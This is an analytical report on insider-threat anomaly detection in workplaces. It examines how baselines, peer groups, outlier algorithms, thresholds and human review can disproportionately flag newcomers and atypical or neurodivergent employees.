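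Suppose the newcomer is the archivist from the previous section, who opens 1,000 files a day in a role where the average is 200. The table shows what happens on a day when the archivist opens exactly 1,000 files, given the role's standard deviation of 100.

| Days of own history | Weight on own average | Baseline used | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 400 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 600 | 4.0 |
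| 5 | 63% | 700 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 77% | 815 | 1.8 |

A 3-sigma rule would flag the archivist on each of the first five days, and for longer if the software left flagged days out of the baseline. Shrinkage therefore helps typical newcomers but holds atypical ones to the role's average. The margin would also be too narrow for a newcomer whose work varies more than is usual for the role, as may be true of some people with ADHD.

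The role's average might never drop out of the baseline. A 14-day window contains about ten working days, so n stops at ten and the role's average keeps 23% of the weight however long the archivist stays. The baseline settles at 815 files, and the rule flags any day above 1,115, which includes about one in eight of the archivist's ordinary days. With κ = 10, the baseline would settle at 600 and the rule would flag most days. If n counts logins rather than days, the problem fades quickly for anyone who logs in dozens of times a day, so the designer's choice of what to count can matter more to an atypical employee than the formula.

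Shrinkage also does little for someone who has just changed roles. With κ = 3 and ten days of history from the old job, that history still makes up 77% of the baseline.

### How the framework performed

Ghantasala and colleagues report a negative result from their test on the Los Alamos records. They used about 16 million login events from 1,231 accounts over 30 days. They scored each user's day as a whole, and 60 of the 13,102 user-days contained red-team activity.

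The full detector scored an attack above ordinary activity about 73% of the time (its ROC-AUC), compared with 76% for two simple methods. One counted the computers a user had connected to for the first time, and the other was an isolation forest that used only activity counts. The full detector's ten highest scores on each of 16 days gave 160 flags, of which seven were attack days, while the isolation forest found 11.

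Removing the novelty and rarity features from the full detector hardly changed its ROC-AUC and increased the number of attack days it caught from seven to 11. This suggests that suppressing first-time indicators for newcomers would not weaken detection much. But the simple rule that relied entirely on new connections had a better ROC-AUC than the full detector, so novelty does carry some information about attacks. With only 60 attack days, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

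The Los Alamos data also had no job roles, so the researchers grouped accounts by similar activity instead. They did not compare false alarms by length of service, so the experiment does not measure how much shrinkage or suppression helps new employees. The researchers acknowledge that new employees' baselines remain weak.

The framework's second stage is a classifier that sorts flagged activity into types of attack or labels it "expected", a class meant to capture recurring false alarms. In principle, this could spare people with innocent but unusual habits. On synthetic attacks, with enough training examples, it achieved an average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of cases found) of 0.88. But on real attacks, it labelled six of the seven red-team days in the flagged set as expected. It also dismissed 83% of slow, low-volume synthetic attacks when its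 training included no attacks of that type.

### The security case for watching new hires

Employers have good reason to pay attention to new accounts. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money and sometimes steal data. The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one operation that used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 US companies. One worker took export-controlled files from a defence contractor. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 infiltrated companies in a year, an increase of 220%.

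A case reported by the security firm LevelBlue provides direct evidence for early monitoring. A company hired a remote employee on 15 August 2025, and its software spent about six days learning a baseline of logins from China. On 21 August, a login from St. Louis triggered a high-severity alert. The next day's login came from an address associated with a VPN service that North Korean workers use, and the company revoked the account on 25 August. A 30-day grace period would have suppressed the first alert. However, an honest newcomer who travelled or turned on a similar VPN after a week would have departed from the baseline in the same way, so the link to known North Korean infrastructure was much more specific evidence than the departure itself.

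In other cases a personal baseline would have helped little, because the impostor behaved consistently from the start. Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* describes three accounts at an Australian healthcare organisation. Over six months, their activity fell mostly outside business hours and peaked at 9 a.m. North Korean time. Peer comparison might have flagged those hours, but it might also have flagged any honest employee who worked at night. The evidence that exposed the workers included passports issued one day apart in the same city and electricity bills with identical typing errors. At another company, investigators found a remote-control device attached to a new hire's laptop within hours of delivery.

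Official advice also tends to favour this kind of check. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a warning from several governments, lists forged documents, mismatched payment names and multiple accounts on one internet address as warning signs. Some of its other signs, such as very long hours or refusing video calls, also apply to many innocent people, and the alert advises suspicion when several signs occur together.

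Newcomers may not be the costliest risk either. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2026 figures, which the accounting firm PBMares summarises, fraudsters employed for less than a year caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those employed for more than ten years. These figures cover only known frauds. They don't measure how likely a given employee is to commit fraud, and they are of little use for judging the risk of espionage. Checks at hiring also have limits, since 88% of the fraudsters had passed them without a warning sign, according to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026).

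The threat of impostors justifies close checks on identity and equipment, and some monitoring from the first day. It is a weaker reason to treat every departure from a newcomer's five-day baseline as suspicious. Employers can also reduce the damage an impostor could do by closing sensitive files to all new accounts, which doesn't require judging anyone's behaviour. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reports that the firm Material Security traced 2,429 fake applicants over a year, of whom 27 reached onboarding. At one company where this happened, 68% of some 400,000 files containing Social Security numbers were open to any account in the company or to anyone with a link.

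## Comparison with peers and the problem of small groups

Peer comparison can keep a newcomer who behaves like the rest of the team from being flagged, but only if the software compares them with the right people. Products choose peers from job records, shared files, mailing lists or behaviour, and some employees have no close match in any of these. Common detection methods can then give high anomaly scores to people whose habits are rare, including small groups who all behave alike.

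### How software chooses peers

Microsoft Sentinel ranks each user's 20 closest peers by the mailing lists and security groups (lists that control access to files and systems) they share, giving more weight to smaller groups. Microsoft says the weighting uses TF-IDF, a method from text search, where a rare word identifies a document better than a common one.

The textbook formula gives a group of n people in a company of N a weight of ln(N/n). In a company of 10,000, the all-staff mailing list has a weight of 0, a department of 500 has a weight of 3.0, and a team of eight has a weight of 7.1. The mailing list of a 15-person staff choir has a weight of 6.5, so being in the same choir would count almost as much as being in the same team.

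Microsoft Purview, a separate product that looks for employees who leak or steal data, adds up the files each person sends out of the company by various routes. By default, it compares the total with the norm for the whole organisation over the past 30 days. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* also describes three kinds of peer group: people who use similar SharePoint sites (shared online folders), people close to each other in the hierarchy, and people close in the hierarchy who also have similar job titles, such as Senior Sales Manager and Lead Sales Manager. If the company's directory has no hierarchy or job titles, Purview uses only the shared sites.

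Other vendors calculate peer groups from behaviour. Splunk uses patterns such as login activity, recalculates the groups daily and puts each active account in exactly one. This could help night workers, because the software might group them together. But an employee who resembles nobody is still assigned to a group, and one whose habits vary might move between groups. Exabeam's *Who do I belong to?* describes a method that lets a user belong to several groups to different degrees, depending on how closely their behaviour matches the other members'.

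### People without true peers

The archivist from the earlier examples may be the only one in the company. Purview would find nobody with a similar title, and in its other groups it might compare the archivist with office managers who open far fewer files. A longer record doesn't help, because it only confirms this difference.

A part-time employee who works two days a week will probably send fewer files in a month than a full-time colleague, so Purview's monthly total may make them less likely to be flagged. A daily total could make them more likely to be flagged if they fit most of a week's work into those two days.

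People who use assistive technology may stand out because of their tools. Sentinel records whether an app, browser or device is uncommon among the user's peers, based on the past 180 days for apps and devices and the past 30 days for browsers. An employee who signs in to a dictation service, or who chose a browser because it works well with a screen reader, may be the only person in the team using that tool. The tool soon stops being unusual for this employee, but it remains uncommon among peers until colleagues use it too. This is an inference from Microsoft's definitions, not a measured effect, and these markers only contribute to a score.

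### How small groups distort the average

Exabeam expects small peer groups to trigger more alerts than large ones, because behaviour that looks odd among a few people often looks ordinary among many. Sampling error has a similar effect. Suppose the software compares an employee with five colleagues, and all six people's daily file counts follow the same normal distribution. The arithmetic is the same as for a newcomer with five days of history, so a 3-sigma rule flags 5.2% of innocent days instead of 0.27%. The newcomer's history grows, but the team may stay the same size. Months of records give a better estimate of how those five colleagues behave, but don't increase the number of people in the comparison.

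A small group can also hide extreme behaviour if the software includes the employee being scored in the group's mean and standard deviation, because an extreme value raises both. In a group of n people, no one's z-score can then exceed (n − 1)/√n. For ten people the limit is 2.85, so a 3-sigma rule could never flag anyone, even a thief who copied every file in the company.

### Local outlier factor

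Many detectors don't need named peer groups. They treat each person as a point whose coordinates are the measured features, such as start time and files opened, and look for points that lie apart from the others. A popular method called the local outlier factor (LOF) compares each point with its nearest neighbours. The designer chooses the number of neighbours, k, and the software then works in four steps:

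1. It finds each point's k nearest neighbours and records the distance to the furthest of them, the k-distance.
2. It measures the distance from the point to each neighbour. If the neighbour's own k-distance is larger, it uses that instead, which makes the result more stable.
3. It averages these distances and takes the inverse, which gives the density around the point.
4. It divides the average density around the neighbours by the density around the point itself.

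A score near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a score well above 1 means they are sparser.

Now suppose eight employees share an unusual routine. Each is close to the other seven but ten times as far from everybody else. If k is 5, all of a member's nearest neighbours come from the group of eight, and the score is 1. If k is 20, the neighbours include 13 people from the majority, who live in a much denser region. A derivation in Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, leads to this approximation for k greater than m:

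score ≈ (m + (k − m) × R) / k

Here m is the number of companions in the small group, and R is the ratio of the distance between the groups to the distance within them. With m = 7 and R = 10, the score is 3.7 for k = 10 and 6.9 for k = 20. The same eight people can therefore look normal or highly anomalous depending on k, a setting that has nothing to do with their conduct.

Designers have a security reason to choose a large k. Thieves who work together also form a small cluster, and if k is too small, they hide one another, an effect called masking. Ding and colleagues show that LOF can detect such a cluster only if k exceeds its size. But a k large enough to expose eight thieves will also raise the scores of eight innocent people whose shared routine is equally isolated.

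### Isolation forest

The isolation forest separates points with random cuts. It takes a sample of the data, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then splits each part in the same way until every point is alone. This makes one "tree". The software typically builds 100 trees, each from a sample of 256 points.

The score depends on h, the average number of cuts needed to isolate a point:

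score = 2^(−h/c)

The constant c is the typical number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. A point that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes two cuts scores 0.87.

Random cuts are more likely to fall in wide gaps. Suppose 992 of a company's 1,000 employees start work between 8 and 10 a.m. and the other eight start at around 6 p.m. A cut on start time then has about an 80% chance of falling in the empty eight hours between them. The average sample contains only two of the eight, so one more cut will usually separate them. If 200 people started in the evening, the average sample would contain 51 of them, and isolating any one would take several more cuts. An evening worker's score therefore depends on both how far their hours are from everyone else's and how many other people work in the evening.

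### Simulations of unequal groups

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, simulated two groups of equal size and then progressively reduced the relative size of one. As the gap grew, the smaller group's outlier scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's. They argue that outlier detectors are designed to find statistical minorities, so they can also flag social minorities whose membership has nothing to do with wrongdoing.

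Ding and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They simulated two groups, a and b, of 1,000 people each, with the same base rate of wrongdoing (10% in the main experiments). Each person had 15 features: five related to group membership, five related to wrongdoing and five irrelevant. They then altered group b in one of four ways and ran four detectors: LOF, the isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct each record, and it gives high scores to records it reconstructs badly. FairOD is an autoencoder that Shekhar and colleagues designed to flag groups at equal rates. Each detector flagged as many people as there were wrongdoers in the data.

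| Change to group b | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | Flags b less, and wrongly flags more of a | Flags b much more | Flags b more | Little difference |
| More variable features, scattered wrongdoers | More false positives in b | More false positives in b | More false positives in b | More false positives in b |
| Fewer wrongdoers | Lower precision in b | Lower precision in b | Lower precision in b | Lower precision in b |
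| Split into small clusters | Far more false positives in b | Slightly more | More | More, though flag rates are closer |

In the group-size test, the researchers removed up to 80% of group b, leaving about 200 people against 1,000. The isolation forest then wrongly flagged members of the smaller group much more often, because they were more thinly spread and easier to isolate. LOF, a widely used detector, instead flagged fewer people in group b and more innocent people in group a. It compares each point with its neighbours, and the wrongdoers in the thinned-out group no longer stood out from theirs. A smaller group therefore does not always get more flags.

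The effect of greater variability depended on whether the wrongdoers behaved alike. When they did, and formed a separate cluster, the detectors performed well and treated the groups similarly. When the wrongdoers were scattered, all four detectors failed to distinguish them from innocent members of group b with extreme values. Employees who steal data for different reasons and by different methods would probably look more like the scattered case.

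Suppose two equally large groups of innocent people have the same average on some measure of behaviour, but the standard deviation in one is 1.5 times that in the other. If both groups follow normal distributions and the software flags the most extreme 1% of everyone, it flags about 2% of the more variable group and 0.05% of the other, so the more variable group receives about 98% of the flags. That group's greater variation can come from differences between its members, so each person may still be consistent from day to day.

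In another test, Ding and colleagues shifted group b's average on the features related to wrongdoing. This did not affect the detectors as long as the groups also differed clearly in other features. Group b's 1,000 members were enough to set their own standard of normal behaviour, but an archivist or a handful of evening workers are too few to do so.

The paper's main conclusion is that results can be unfair even without faulty data. The researchers introduced the changes as biases, such as poor sampling or noisy measurement, but real groups can differ naturally in how spread out, variable or internally diverse they are. The results were much the same when the researchers gave the groups different base rates from the start instead of deleting wrongdoers from one. An employer with complete, accurate logs could therefore still flag one group unfairly.

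The fourth change may be the most relevant to neurodivergent employees. Ding and colleagues intended it to represent people who hide their group membership for fear of discrimination and so resemble the other group in only some features. They note that a naturally diverse group would have the same structure. Neurodivergent employees may well be such a group, since their working habits can differ so much from person to person. But this is a guess about workplace data that the simulation can't confirm. Its base rate of 10% is also far higher than any employer would expect, and the researchers tuned three of the four detectors using the correct answers, which an employer would not have.

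### Detectors designed to treat groups equally

In *Fair Outlier Detection*, P and Abraham (2020) modified LOF to produce FairLOF. They give the example of a dataset that is 75% male, where people of the same gender tend to have similar features. A woman will have more distant neighbours than an equally unusual man because there are fewer women nearby, so LOF will give her a higher score. FairLOF compensates by reducing the k-distance of people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups.

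The reduction is also proportional to the group's share of the data, because the designers wanted to avoid overcorrecting for very small groups. If all of someone's neighbours belong to other groups and the formula's remaining factors equal 1, the k-distance falls by 25% for a person whose group makes up 25% of the workforce, but by only 2% for a person whose group makes up 2%. FairLOF may therefore do little for the smallest groups.

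An ordinary autoencoder is trained to minimise its total reconstruction error, and a small group contributes little to that total, so the network mostly learns the majority's patterns. In FairOD, Shekhar and colleagues added a training penalty for any correlation between a person's score and their group. With that penalty alone, a detector could achieve equal flag rates by picking people at random, or by finding real wrongdoers in one group and choosing at random in the other. They therefore added a second penalty for departing from the original detector's ranking within each group. This keeps the people who looked most suspicious at the top of their group's list, but it also keeps any mistakes in the original ranking.

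Across six datasets, FairOD improved the measure of equal flag rates ninefold on average over the ordinary autoencoder. Two datasets were synthetic, and the others covered income, credit, tweets and internet advertisements, so none recorded employees' activity.

Equal flag rates can still hide poor accuracy. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, argue that earlier fair detectors mislabel many normal members of the smaller group. Their own detector, FairAD, gives the smaller group more weight in training and encourages the network to represent both groups similarly. In an example with images of handwritten digits, each detector flagged 1,200 images:

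| Detector | Larger group: flagged | Of which real anomalies | Smaller group: flagged | Of which real anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairOD | 984 | 117 (12%) | 216 | 35 (16%) |
| FairSVDD | 424 | 292 (69%) | 776 | 198 (26%) |
| FairAD | 809 | 630 (78%) | 391 | 247 (63%) |

FairSVDD, another earlier fair detector, wrongly flagged 578 images from the smaller group, compared with 144 for FairAD. FairOD wrongly flagged 181, but it was so inaccurate overall that its flags would have been little use for either group. FairAD did best here, but distinguishing digits is very different from judging whether an employee had a good reason to download 300 files.

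### When the groups' base rates differ

The usual objection to equal flag rates is that one group may contain more wrongdoers. In an extreme case simulated by Ding and colleagues, group a had 100 wrongdoers among 1,000 people and group b had 20 among 920. Suppose a detector could identify the 120 wrongdoers without error but had to flag both groups at the same rate. If it flagged 120 people, about 62 would be in group a and 58 in group b. It would miss about 38 wrongdoers in group a and flag about 38 innocent people in group b.

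P and Abraham know of this objection and still prefer equal rates. They argue that the inconvenience of being flagged should be shared in proportion to group size, because people don't choose their gender or ethnicity and should not bear a greater burden through bad luck. Ding and colleagues are more willing to accept unequal rates where there is evidence that base rates differ.

The objection is much weaker where wrongdoing is rare, as it is in most workplaces. Suppose one group of 1,000 employees contains one wrongdoer, another group of the same size contains four, and the system flags 20 people in each. Even if it catches all five wrongdoers, it flags 19 innocent people in the first group and 16 in the second, or 1.9% and 1.6%. A fourfold difference in base rates therefore changes the false-positive rate by only 0.3 percentage points. An employer would also need many confirmed cases to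 show that the base rates differed. For insider-threat detection, equal flag rates are a reasonable approximation to equal treatment of innocent people, provided the detector is equally good at finding wrongdoers in each group.

### The need for group labels

A more serious obstacle is that all these methods need labels showing who belongs to which group, and employers rarely have them for neurodivergence. Many people have no diagnosis or choose not to disclose one. FairLOF needs a label for everyone it scores, so the software would use a sensitive characteristic to decide whom to flag. Shekhar and colleagues note that this is unlawful in several important settings. FairOD and FairAD need labels only during training, so a vendor could in principle train a detector on data from volunteers and then use it on people whose diagnoses are unknown. That would work only if the volunteers behaved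 like the employees who had not come forward.

A single label such as "neurodivergent" might not be enough. A detector could flag neurodivergent employees at the average rate overall, yet flag those with one kind of routine very often and the rest hardly at all. Ding and colleagues suggest using more specific labels for diverse groups. But Shekhar and colleagues avoid dividing people by combinations of characteristics, because the resulting groups may be too small for the detector to learn from reliably.

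Employers can reduce false positives without labels by not acting on peer deviation alone. The hybrid system described earlier, from *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026), required several kinds of evidence before confirming a person as a threat. In simulations with eight malicious insiders, this cut the number of innocent people confirmed as threats from 33.7 per run to 0.2, although confirmation took longer. The simulated employees had only the habits that the researchers gave them, so real staff would probably behave less predictably. Kausar and colleagues also tested the method on records of 252 users over 501 days from CERT r4.2, a synthetic benchmark, using features that include each user's deviation from others in the same role. The method again reduced false positives, but it isn't possible to tell from the lower total whether the remaining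 ones fell mainly on people with unusual habits.

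## Thresholds, many indicators and rare wrongdoing

Even a system that treated all employees alike would flag mostly innocent people, because so few employees are doing anything wrong. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, five of whom are stealing data. Over a year, its software catches 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags about 100 innocent people and four or five thieves, so precision is about 4%. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

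precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Better detection would hardly help, since five thieves among 105 flagged people is still less than 5%. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut it from 1% to 0.045%, or about one in every 2,200 innocent people.

### Axelsson's analysis

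*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to computer security. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, where 100,000 events are logged and two intrusions occur each day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the site gets one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of alarms are real if the system catches every intrusion. At 1 in 1,000, it gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is at most about 2%. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms at that rate.

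Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests in the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, but these results came from a single study. Axelsson also noted that the example fits anomaly detection less well when an intruder uses a stolen account for a long time and leaves many traces.

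These rates are per event, so they can't be compared with the 1% of people in the first example. At Axelsson's site, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 events means roughly four false alarms per user per day. The period a rate covers also matters. If the 1% applied to each working day instead of the whole year, and the days were independent, the software would flag 92% of innocent employees at least once in 250 days.

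Field data show how low precision can be. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. The alerts came from four years at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, while 49% had a legitimate explanation. Many of the rest were failed attacks from outside, so the study doesn't give a false-positive rate for employees.

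Insider-threat detectors can look much better in published tests than in practice because wrongdoers make up a much larger share of the people in the test data. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), the CERT r4.2 benchmark has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees. On data like these, the software in the first example, unchanged, would have a precision of 87%.

### A group with a higher false-positive rate

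Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 employees are atypical and have three times the false-positive rate of their colleagues, while the company still flags 100 innocent people in all. About 14 of the 100 are atypical. The group makes up 5% of the staff and 13.6% of the innocent people flagged. The formula for this share is

share of false flags = f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

where f is the group's share of innocent staff and r is its false-positive rate divided by everyone else's. With f at 5%, the share reaches 34% when r is 10 and half when r is 19. At a ratio of three, most false flags still fall on typical employees, so an analyst working through the cases might not notice the disparity.

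A flag is also weaker evidence against an atypical employee. If thieves are equally common in both groups and equally easy to catch, about 1.6% of flagged atypical employees are thieves, compared with about 4.7% of the other flagged employees. An analyst who gives every flag the same weight will be too suspicious of atypical employees.

### Counting many weak indicators

Many systems combine weak signs, such as an odd hour, a new device and a large download. With enough indicators, some innocent people will match many of them by chance, even though it seems unlikely that an innocent person would show many signs at once.

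In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks people against 1,000 yes-or-no indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but the system flags a match on any 15, and there are vastly many such combinations. The number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, which gives a 0.0226% chance of 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

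Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. That standard is too strict for most employers. In a company of 10,000, the same rule would flag about two innocent people each time it is run, far fewer than the 100 in the first example.

The rule flags many more innocent people if the company adds indicators without raising the threshold. With 2,000 indicators, an innocent person matches ten on average, and the system flags 8.3% of innocent people, or about 830 in the company. Pollanen argues that this will happen to any system with a fixed threshold if the amount of data it collects keeps growing exponentially.

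The figure of 226 also depends on the indicators being independent. But one business trip can produce an odd login hour, a new network and a new country. Suppose the 1,000 indicators come in 200 sets of five that always appear together. An innocent person still matches five indicators on average, but matching three sets is now enough to reach 15, so the system flags about 8% of innocent people instead of 0.02%. Pollanen recognises that correlation between indicators makes false alarms more common.

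*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* describes a system whose sensitivity to a user's later behaviour depends on the user's earlier alerts, whether true or false. A few false flags may therefore make someone easier to flag again.

### What a higher threshold does to the disparity

Raising the threshold is the simplest response to too many false flags. This reduces the total but can also concentrate the remaining flags on atypical people. Suppose the 500 atypical employees have a 1% chance of matching each of Pollanen's 1,000 indicators, instead of 0.5%. The table shows the case where everyone is innocent.

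| Matches required | Typical employees flagged (of 9,500) | Atypical employees flagged (of 500) | Ratio of the two rates | Atypical share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 302 (3.2%) | 271 (54%) | 17 | 47% |
| 15 | 2 (0.023%) | 42 (8.3%) | 370 | 95% |
| 20 | Almost none (0.00003%) | 2 (0.35%) | 10,000 | Over 99% |

Requiring one more match nearly doubles the ratio, because atypical employees are twice as likely to match any given indicator. The ratio also rose with the threshold in the earlier pooled-spread example, from 3.2 at 3 sigma to about 7 at 4 sigma.

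Pollanen illustrates the effect by checking census records of 30,162 people against 15 indicators, such as long working hours, self-employment, a graduate degree and foreign birth. On average, Asian and Pacific Islander men matched the most indicators and Black women the fewest.

| Matches required | Everyone flagged | Asian and Pacific Islander men | Black women | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
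|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.7% | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 | 53 |
| 5 | 13.8% | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 | 32 |
| 7 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 0.07% | 107 | 8 |

The ratio of 107 depends on a single flagged woman. At seven matches, the rule flagged 46 of the 601 men and one of the 1,399 women. If it had flagged two women, the ratio would have been about 54. Pollanen also chose the indicators for illustration, and none of them is a sign of wrongdoing. The example shows that the effect can occur in real data with correlated indicators, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in workplace monitoring.

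Raising the threshold also increases the ratio between the groups' rates while narrowing the gap. Moving it from three to seven made the ratio far more unequal, but spared most of the men who would otherwise have been flagged. An innocent person in the worse-affected group is better off with the higher threshold. The growing ratio matters more for how people interpret the flags, since nearly everyone an analyst sees may come to belong to the same group.

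### Whether refinement can help

Pollanen concludes that, beyond a critical scale, neither adjusting the threshold nor using better algorithms can prevent failure, and that equal outcomes require equally intensive monitoring of each group. This conclusion depends on the model's premises that each group has a fixed chance of matching an indicator, every indicator counts equally, and one threshold applies to everyone. The model also treats people as independent of one another. A shared event such as an office move would violate that assumption and cause false flags to cluster.

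An employer can change several of these premises, beginning with the chance of a match. In Pollanen's example of two neighbourhoods, the groups differ because the system monitors one more closely, whereas in an office that logs everyone equally, atypical people match more indicators because of how the software defines normal. Comparing each person with their own past behaviour could remove the excess matches of people with steady habits. If it did so for every indicator in the example, atypical employees' chance of reaching 15 matches would fall from 8.3% to 0.023%. This comparison would help newcomers and people with irregular routines less.

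The company could also set separate thresholds for typical and atypical employees. Pollanen accepts that this might equalise false-positive rates, but objects that it would only encode the underlying inequality in a different form. In the example, a threshold of 23 for atypical employees would reduce their false-positive rate to 0.03%, close to everyone else's. The more serious objection, as with personal margins, is that the system would miss more thefts. If stealing data adds 12 matches on average, the system catches 72% of typical thieves with a threshold of 15 and 44% of atypical thieves with a threshold of 23. The company would not need to know anyone's diagnosis, because it could base each person's threshold on how many indicators they usually match.

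The company could also look for better evidence, such as contact with honeypots, which are decoy files or controls that nobody needs for their work. In *When Suspicion Adds Up*, Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) model honeypots and calculate the lowest false-positive rate for a system that must catch at least 99% of malicious insiders. In one scenario, the system flags 63% of innocent insiders if it acts on the first contact with a decoy and 28% if it waits for a second. Waiting for a third lowers the rate to between 6% and 16%, depending on how persistently malicious insiders return to the same decoy.

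Requiring more evidence doesn't always reduce false positives, though. In another scenario, requiring three contacts instead of two raised the false-positive rate from 14% to 22%, because the system needed more decoys to keep catching 99% of malicious insiders, and innocent people came across those too. Mehrani and colleagues assumed the contact rates, so these figures are not estimates for a real company. Decoys may also work less well for some atypical people. An archivist who routinely opens every file in a folder would probably open the decoys too.

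Removing poor indicators can help too. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules at a security operations centre, found that a minority of rules caused much of the unnecessary work, while rules with few false alarms still helped to detect incidents. Pollanen's result is therefore a good reason against adding weak indicators, but it does not show that every refinement must fail.

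### Alert budgets

Ghantasala and colleagues give a formula for setting the threshold by an alert budget. If the system scores N cases a day and the team can review k of them, the threshold is the score that a fraction k/N of recent cases exceeded. A team that can review 20 of 10,000 daily cases would set the threshold to flag the top 0.2% of scores.

The formula controls only the expected number of flags. In the test on the Los Alamos login records, with a budget of ten flags a day, the full detector raised 9.5 and a simpler isolation forest raised 15.8. Only about 5% of each detector's flags pointed to an attack. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers kept every compromised account in the data but only a tenth of the others.

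Capping the number of flags keeps the workload manageable but doesn't make the flags more accurate. A team that reviews ten flags every working day reviews 2,500 a year. If the company had five thieves and each was flagged once, 0.2% of those flags would be correct.

Having less time to investigate has the same effect as raising the threshold. In the example with 500 atypical employees, 47% of the cases investigated would concern atypical people if the team had time for 573, and 95% would if it had time for only 44.

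If the company treats the budget as a quota, protecting one group also shifts flags to others. Suppose it corrects the baselines of its night workers, who then drop out of the daily top ten. The software will lower the threshold and flag other people in their place, who may be just as innocent. The company can avoid this by treating the budget as a maximum and requiring a minimum score, so that the software flags nobody on days when no one reaches that score.

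Ghantasala and colleagues propose two thresholds. Cases above the lower one are sent for review. Above the higher one, the system may act without approval, provided the action does not restrict anyone's access. If the disparity grows with the threshold, as in these examples, atypical people will make up a larger share of the cases the system acts on automatically than of the cases a person reviews first.

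## Workplace insider-threat programmes and human review

Employers run insider-threat programmes to find staff who might steal data, commit sabotage or leak secrets. These programmes usually combine activity scores with observations about the person, such as a conflict with a manager, and people then review the cases. Reviewers can clear innocent employees whom the software has flagged, but they can also mistake an unusual manner for dishonesty. Some systems use the reviewers' verdicts to decide how readily to flag the same employee again.

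### Indicators about the person

A 2011 US executive order created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) to coordinate programmes across the federal government. The features of a mature programme include monitoring the government devices that security-cleared staff can use, using behavioural science to identify warning signs, and assigning risk scores based on "behavioral and workplace factors" (NITTF, 2018). A single score can therefore reflect both what someone did on a computer and how they seem to be coping at work.

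Many of the observations come from colleagues. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes detection as the process by which people's "observable, concerning behaviors" bring them to an employer's attention. CISA updated its main guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new guide aims partly to teach employees which behaviours may signal a risk. A colleague who reports someone for acting strangely is also making a population comparison, but against their own unwritten idea of normal behaviour.

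Software can also look for signs of mood. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a membership body for US agencies and contractors, describes this in *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025). AI can build baselines from logins, file access and communications, and search messages for "emotional disengagement". The warning signs include changes of tone and dips in productivity. INSA says employers should not treat every disengaged employee as a threat, but should notice and evaluate every pattern of disengagement.

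Some lists of insider-threat risk factors include mental health conditions. *A Survey of Methods for Detecting Intentional Insider Threats Against Digital Systems* (Bridgeman, 2021) cites research that names depression, paranoia and schizophrenia as conditions that can raise the risk, along with hostility, frustration and intolerance of criticism. The list does not mention autism or ADHD, but an employee with either condition may also have depression.

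The table sets common indicators beside innocent explanations. These are examples of possible overlap, and nobody has measured how often each occurs.

| Indicator | Possible innocent explanations |
|---|---|
| Work at odd hours | Irregular working habits with ADHD, poor sleep, agreed flexible hours |
| Withdrawal from colleagues | An autistic employee's need for quiet, bereavement, exhaustion |
| Blunt or flat messages | A literal style of communication, writing in a second language |
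| A dip in productivity | Uneven attention, illness, a change of medication |
| Conflict or frustration | A refused request for an adjustment, a noisy office |
| Interest in unfamiliar files | A new project, a habit of researching a subject exhaustively |

Unusual login times and apparent withdrawal can share a cause, just as a single business trip can trigger several login indicators. Someone who works in the evening to avoid a noisy office will log in at unusual times and may seem withdrawn to colleagues.

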